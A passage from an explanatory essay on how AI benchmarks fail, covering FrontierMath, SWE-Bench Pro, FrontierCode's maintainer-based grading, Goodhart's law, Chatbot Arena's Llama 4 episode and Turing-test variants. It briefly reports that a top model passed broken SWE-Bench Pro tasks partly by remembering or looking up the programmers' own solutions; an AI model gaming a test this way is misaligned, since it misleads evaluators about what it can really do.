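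Organisers can also hold items back. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to part of it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which covers the benchmark's hardest problems, reports that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 unpublished problems and their solutions, while Epoch withheld the other 20. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 withheld problems (25 per cent) and three of the other 28 (11 per cent). The numbers are small, but they give no sign that access helped.

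Because of the problems with SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended replacing it with SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit, in which an automated review judged 200 of the tasks broken and a team of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent were broken. It withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

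A pass rate of 80 per cent looks odd on a test with 30 per cent of its tasks broken. This is partly because some of the faulty tests were too lenient and accepted incomplete work. The automated review flagged 4.1 per cent of tasks as faulty in this way, and the engineers flagged 9.4 per cent. Roughly a quarter of the tasks were broken in other ways, and a model should have found these very hard to pass by following the instructions. The best model still passed at least some of them by guessing, remembering or looking up what the programmers had done.

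OpenAI blamed the source of both benchmarks' tasks. Programmers write tests to check one change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and have no reason to allow for every other correct solution. A new set of tasks from the same kind of source had the same fault.

### Whether a maintainer would accept the change

Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark from scratch instead. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by the maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who decide what goes into them. Each maintainer spent more than 40 hours on a task. The benchmark tests whether the maintainer would merge a submitted change, meaning accept it into the project.

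Each task has a list of weighted criteria. Some are blockers, meaning that the maintainer would refuse a solution that failed them. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other solution scores the weighted share of criteria it meets. So a solution that passes every blocker and meets 70 per cent of the criteria by weight scores 70, while one that meets 95 per cent but fails one blocker scores zero.

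Several features of Cognition's benchmark respond to the faults of SWE-bench. A language model rewrites the hidden tests to fit the names a solution uses, so a solution no longer fails for using a different function name. Task authors had to try to cheat their own criteria with a bad solution, then write a good solution unlike the official one and see whether it passed. Graders run any tests a model writes on the old, broken code, where they should fail. Cognition also keeps the tasks private.

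One task shows how much grading still depends on judgement. The model had to route every warning in a program through a new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. Users would see the same text either way, but the maintainer made this a blocker because later changes to the function would affect only the first line of these warnings. Many engineers would probably have accepted the code with a comment. Lu and colleagues admit that designing such criteria is "inherently subjective", and a language model does some of the grading.

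By the autumn, leading models had similar scores on version 1.1. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks with 43 per cent more blockers. Some of the new criteria test thoroughness, for example whether a model that fixes a bug in one place also finds it elsewhere.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
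| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The gap between the best and worst of these six grew from about 10 points to about 28. The new items also changed the ranking, with SWE-2 dropping from third place to fifth. In November Anthropic reported 49.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, which leaves some room before version 2.0 saturates.

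Secrecy makes a benchmark harder to check, as it would also have made Mahoney's compression test. Outsiders can't audit FrontierCode the way OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, and Cognition, which sells coding tools, publishes the scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the earlier version "Not enough info".

### When the score becomes the target

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote, in the context of monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Most people know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

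A benchmark score depends on things besides the ability it is supposed to reflect, such as the style of an answer, familiarity with the type of question, and luck. These may matter little while nobody is trying to raise the score. Once developers choose between versions of a model by their scores, they will favor whatever raises the score most easily, which may not be ability. Shieber's contestants with springs on their shoes are an extreme case. Under a limit on perplexity, the incentive could reverse, because a company would gain from making its model look worse.

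The clearest recent case involved Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the formula that chess federations use:

chance that a voter prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*B − *R*A)/400))

*R*A and *R*B are the two models' ratings. A lead of 100 points means voters prefer the higher-rated model about 64 per cent of the time. This is the item response formula on a different scale, with a rival model in place of a question.

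When Meta announced its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 for one called Maverick, which put it second on LMArena. The rated model was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, different from the one it released, and it wrote long, chatty answers with a lot of emoji. The released version entered the ranking shortly afterwards and came 32nd. LMArena's organisers said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customised model, and they changed their rules.

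Later that month Shivalika Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which reported that Meta had tried 27 private variants on the site before the launch. Testing many variants and publishing the best inflates a score even when none of them is tuned. If 27 versions are equally good and luck typically shifts each rating by 10 points, the highest of the 27 will look about 20 points better than it is. The organisers disputed parts of the paper's analysis. Fresh votes after a launch would remove this luck but not Maverick's other advantage, which was that many voters liked its chatty answers. The organisers have also offered ratings that adjust statistically for the length and formatting of answers, but this helps only with the tricks they already know about.

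### What a list of tasks can stand for

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Deborah Raji and colleagues questioned whether any fixed list of tasks, however clean its items, can measure general ability. The title comes from a children's book in which the *Sesame Street* character Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. After many rooms he reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

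Raji and colleagues thought that the makers of benchmarks such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had gathered what was convenient to gather, and that other researchers then treated a good score as progress in vision or language understanding in general. They did not object to benchmarks for specific, stated tasks, but they wanted researchers to stop making the general claim and to use other methods as well, such as studying a system's errors and testing particular behaviours.

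A pollster can learn about millions of voters by questioning a thousand because the thousand are drawn at random from a known population. Benchmark developers can't sample tasks this way, because nobody has a list of all the tasks that require intelligence. They do have evidence, such as Ho and colleagues' analysis, that a good score on one test helps to predict scores on others. But those other tests are mostly benchmarks too, with definite answers that are easy to mark. Models with similar scores on such tests can still differ widely on messier work, as Epoch found in November.

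Many developers never say what they mean to measure. *Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 paper by Andrew Bean and colleagues, reports a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by 29 experts. Only 16 per cent of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models, and about half were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without clearly defining it. The construct validity of a reasoning test is hard to argue about if its developers haven't said what counts as reasoning. FrontierCode defines its target more clearly. It measures whether a model can write a change that a particular maintainer would accept. That is a narrow ability, but readers know what it is and could in principle check the grades against the maintainer's own decisions.

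### Questions that nobody wrote in advance

Every fault described so far is easier to commit when the questions are fixed. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, the first version of their Californian study, Jones and Bergen (2025) argued for the imitation game by citing concerns that high scores on narrow, unchanging benchmarks may come from memorisation or shortcuts. A live interrogator can ask something new and follow up on a weak answer, and the next interrogator may ask about something else entirely.

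This is an advantage only if interrogators use it, and most of the Californian ones made small talk. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* suggests that better conditions could change that. It compares two versions of the game, with participants from an online marketplace for small paid jobs. In the simple version, a participant chatted for two minutes with one partner and said whether it was human. In the enhanced version, a tester had five minutes with a person and a machine side by side. The tester and the hidden person both earned a bonus that doubled their pay if the tester correctly told the person from the machine, and a short quiz screened out people who hadn't read the instructions. An ordinary language model passed the simple version and failed the enhanced one.

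The experiment changed the time, format, pay and screening at once, so it can't show which mattered. The simple version is also a poor measure, because the partner was always a machine and there was no human score for comparison. Even so, the result suggests that organisers can make the imitation game harder without changing the machine. The researchers would like to add expert interrogators, video, and practical requests such as building a website.

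Chatbot Arena applies the same idea on a much larger scale. Visitors supply the questions, so no developer can store all the answers beforehand, and there are so many votes that luck has little effect on the ratings of well-established models. The ratings also can't saturate in the usual way, because a better model can always beat the current leader. Voters are asked which answer is better, not which player is human as in the imitation game, so a model gains nothing by hiding its skill at arithmetic.

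The site gives up objectivity in return. A rating summarizes opinions, and voters can't easily check a proof or a medical claim, so a confident, well-formatted wrong answer may beat a plain correct one. Voters are also self-selected, and their tastes can change. Ratings only compare the models on the site with each other, so they can't show how close any of them is to a person. Visitors also repeat questions, and a company that collects many of these can train on them, which brings back a mild form of contamination.

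A test can be interactive without a judge. The games in ARC-AGI-3 respond to every move, and a fixed rule counts the actions. But the organisers have to write each game beforehand, so they keep most of them secret.

### Old faults and new ones

| Fault | In the imitation game | In a graded benchmark | Do new items help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores bunch at one end | Weak machines all score near zero | Strong machines all score near the maximum | Yes, until systems catch up |
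| Stored answers | Interrogators invent the questions | Answers get into the training data | Yes, while the items stay private |
| Wrong marks | Judges trust misleading clues | Answer keys and tests contain errors | Yes, if they come from a better source |
| Tuning to the score | A persona chosen because it wins | A variant chosen because it wins | For a while |
| Weak construct validity | Measures likeness to people | Measures whatever tasks were easy to collect | No |

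Contamination is the main fault that graded benchmarks added. Both the Turing Test and graded benchmarks produce wrong marks, but the benchmarks' errors are easier to find. OpenAI's engineers could point to the line of a test that required `get_annotation`, and anyone can fix such a line, whereas nobody can correct a judge's hunch in the same way.

Replacing a benchmark's items is slow when each takes a maintainer a week, and scores on the old and new versions can't be compared unless someone tests some models on both, as Cognition did with eight. The imitation game has no items to replace. An organiser can make it harder for strong machines by lengthening it or paying the judges better, but can't make it distinguish between very weak ones.

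New questions only partly solve the problem of tuning. They help when a model has learned the old answers, but not when it has learned what a certain kind of question rewards, since the new questions are usually of the same kind. The last fault doesn't depend on the particular questions at all. Lu and colleagues cite experiments by METR in which models that scored high on the older coding benchmarks often produced changes that maintainers would have rejected. Adding 500 more bug reports to those benchmarks, even with correct tests and secret answers, would not have revealed this.
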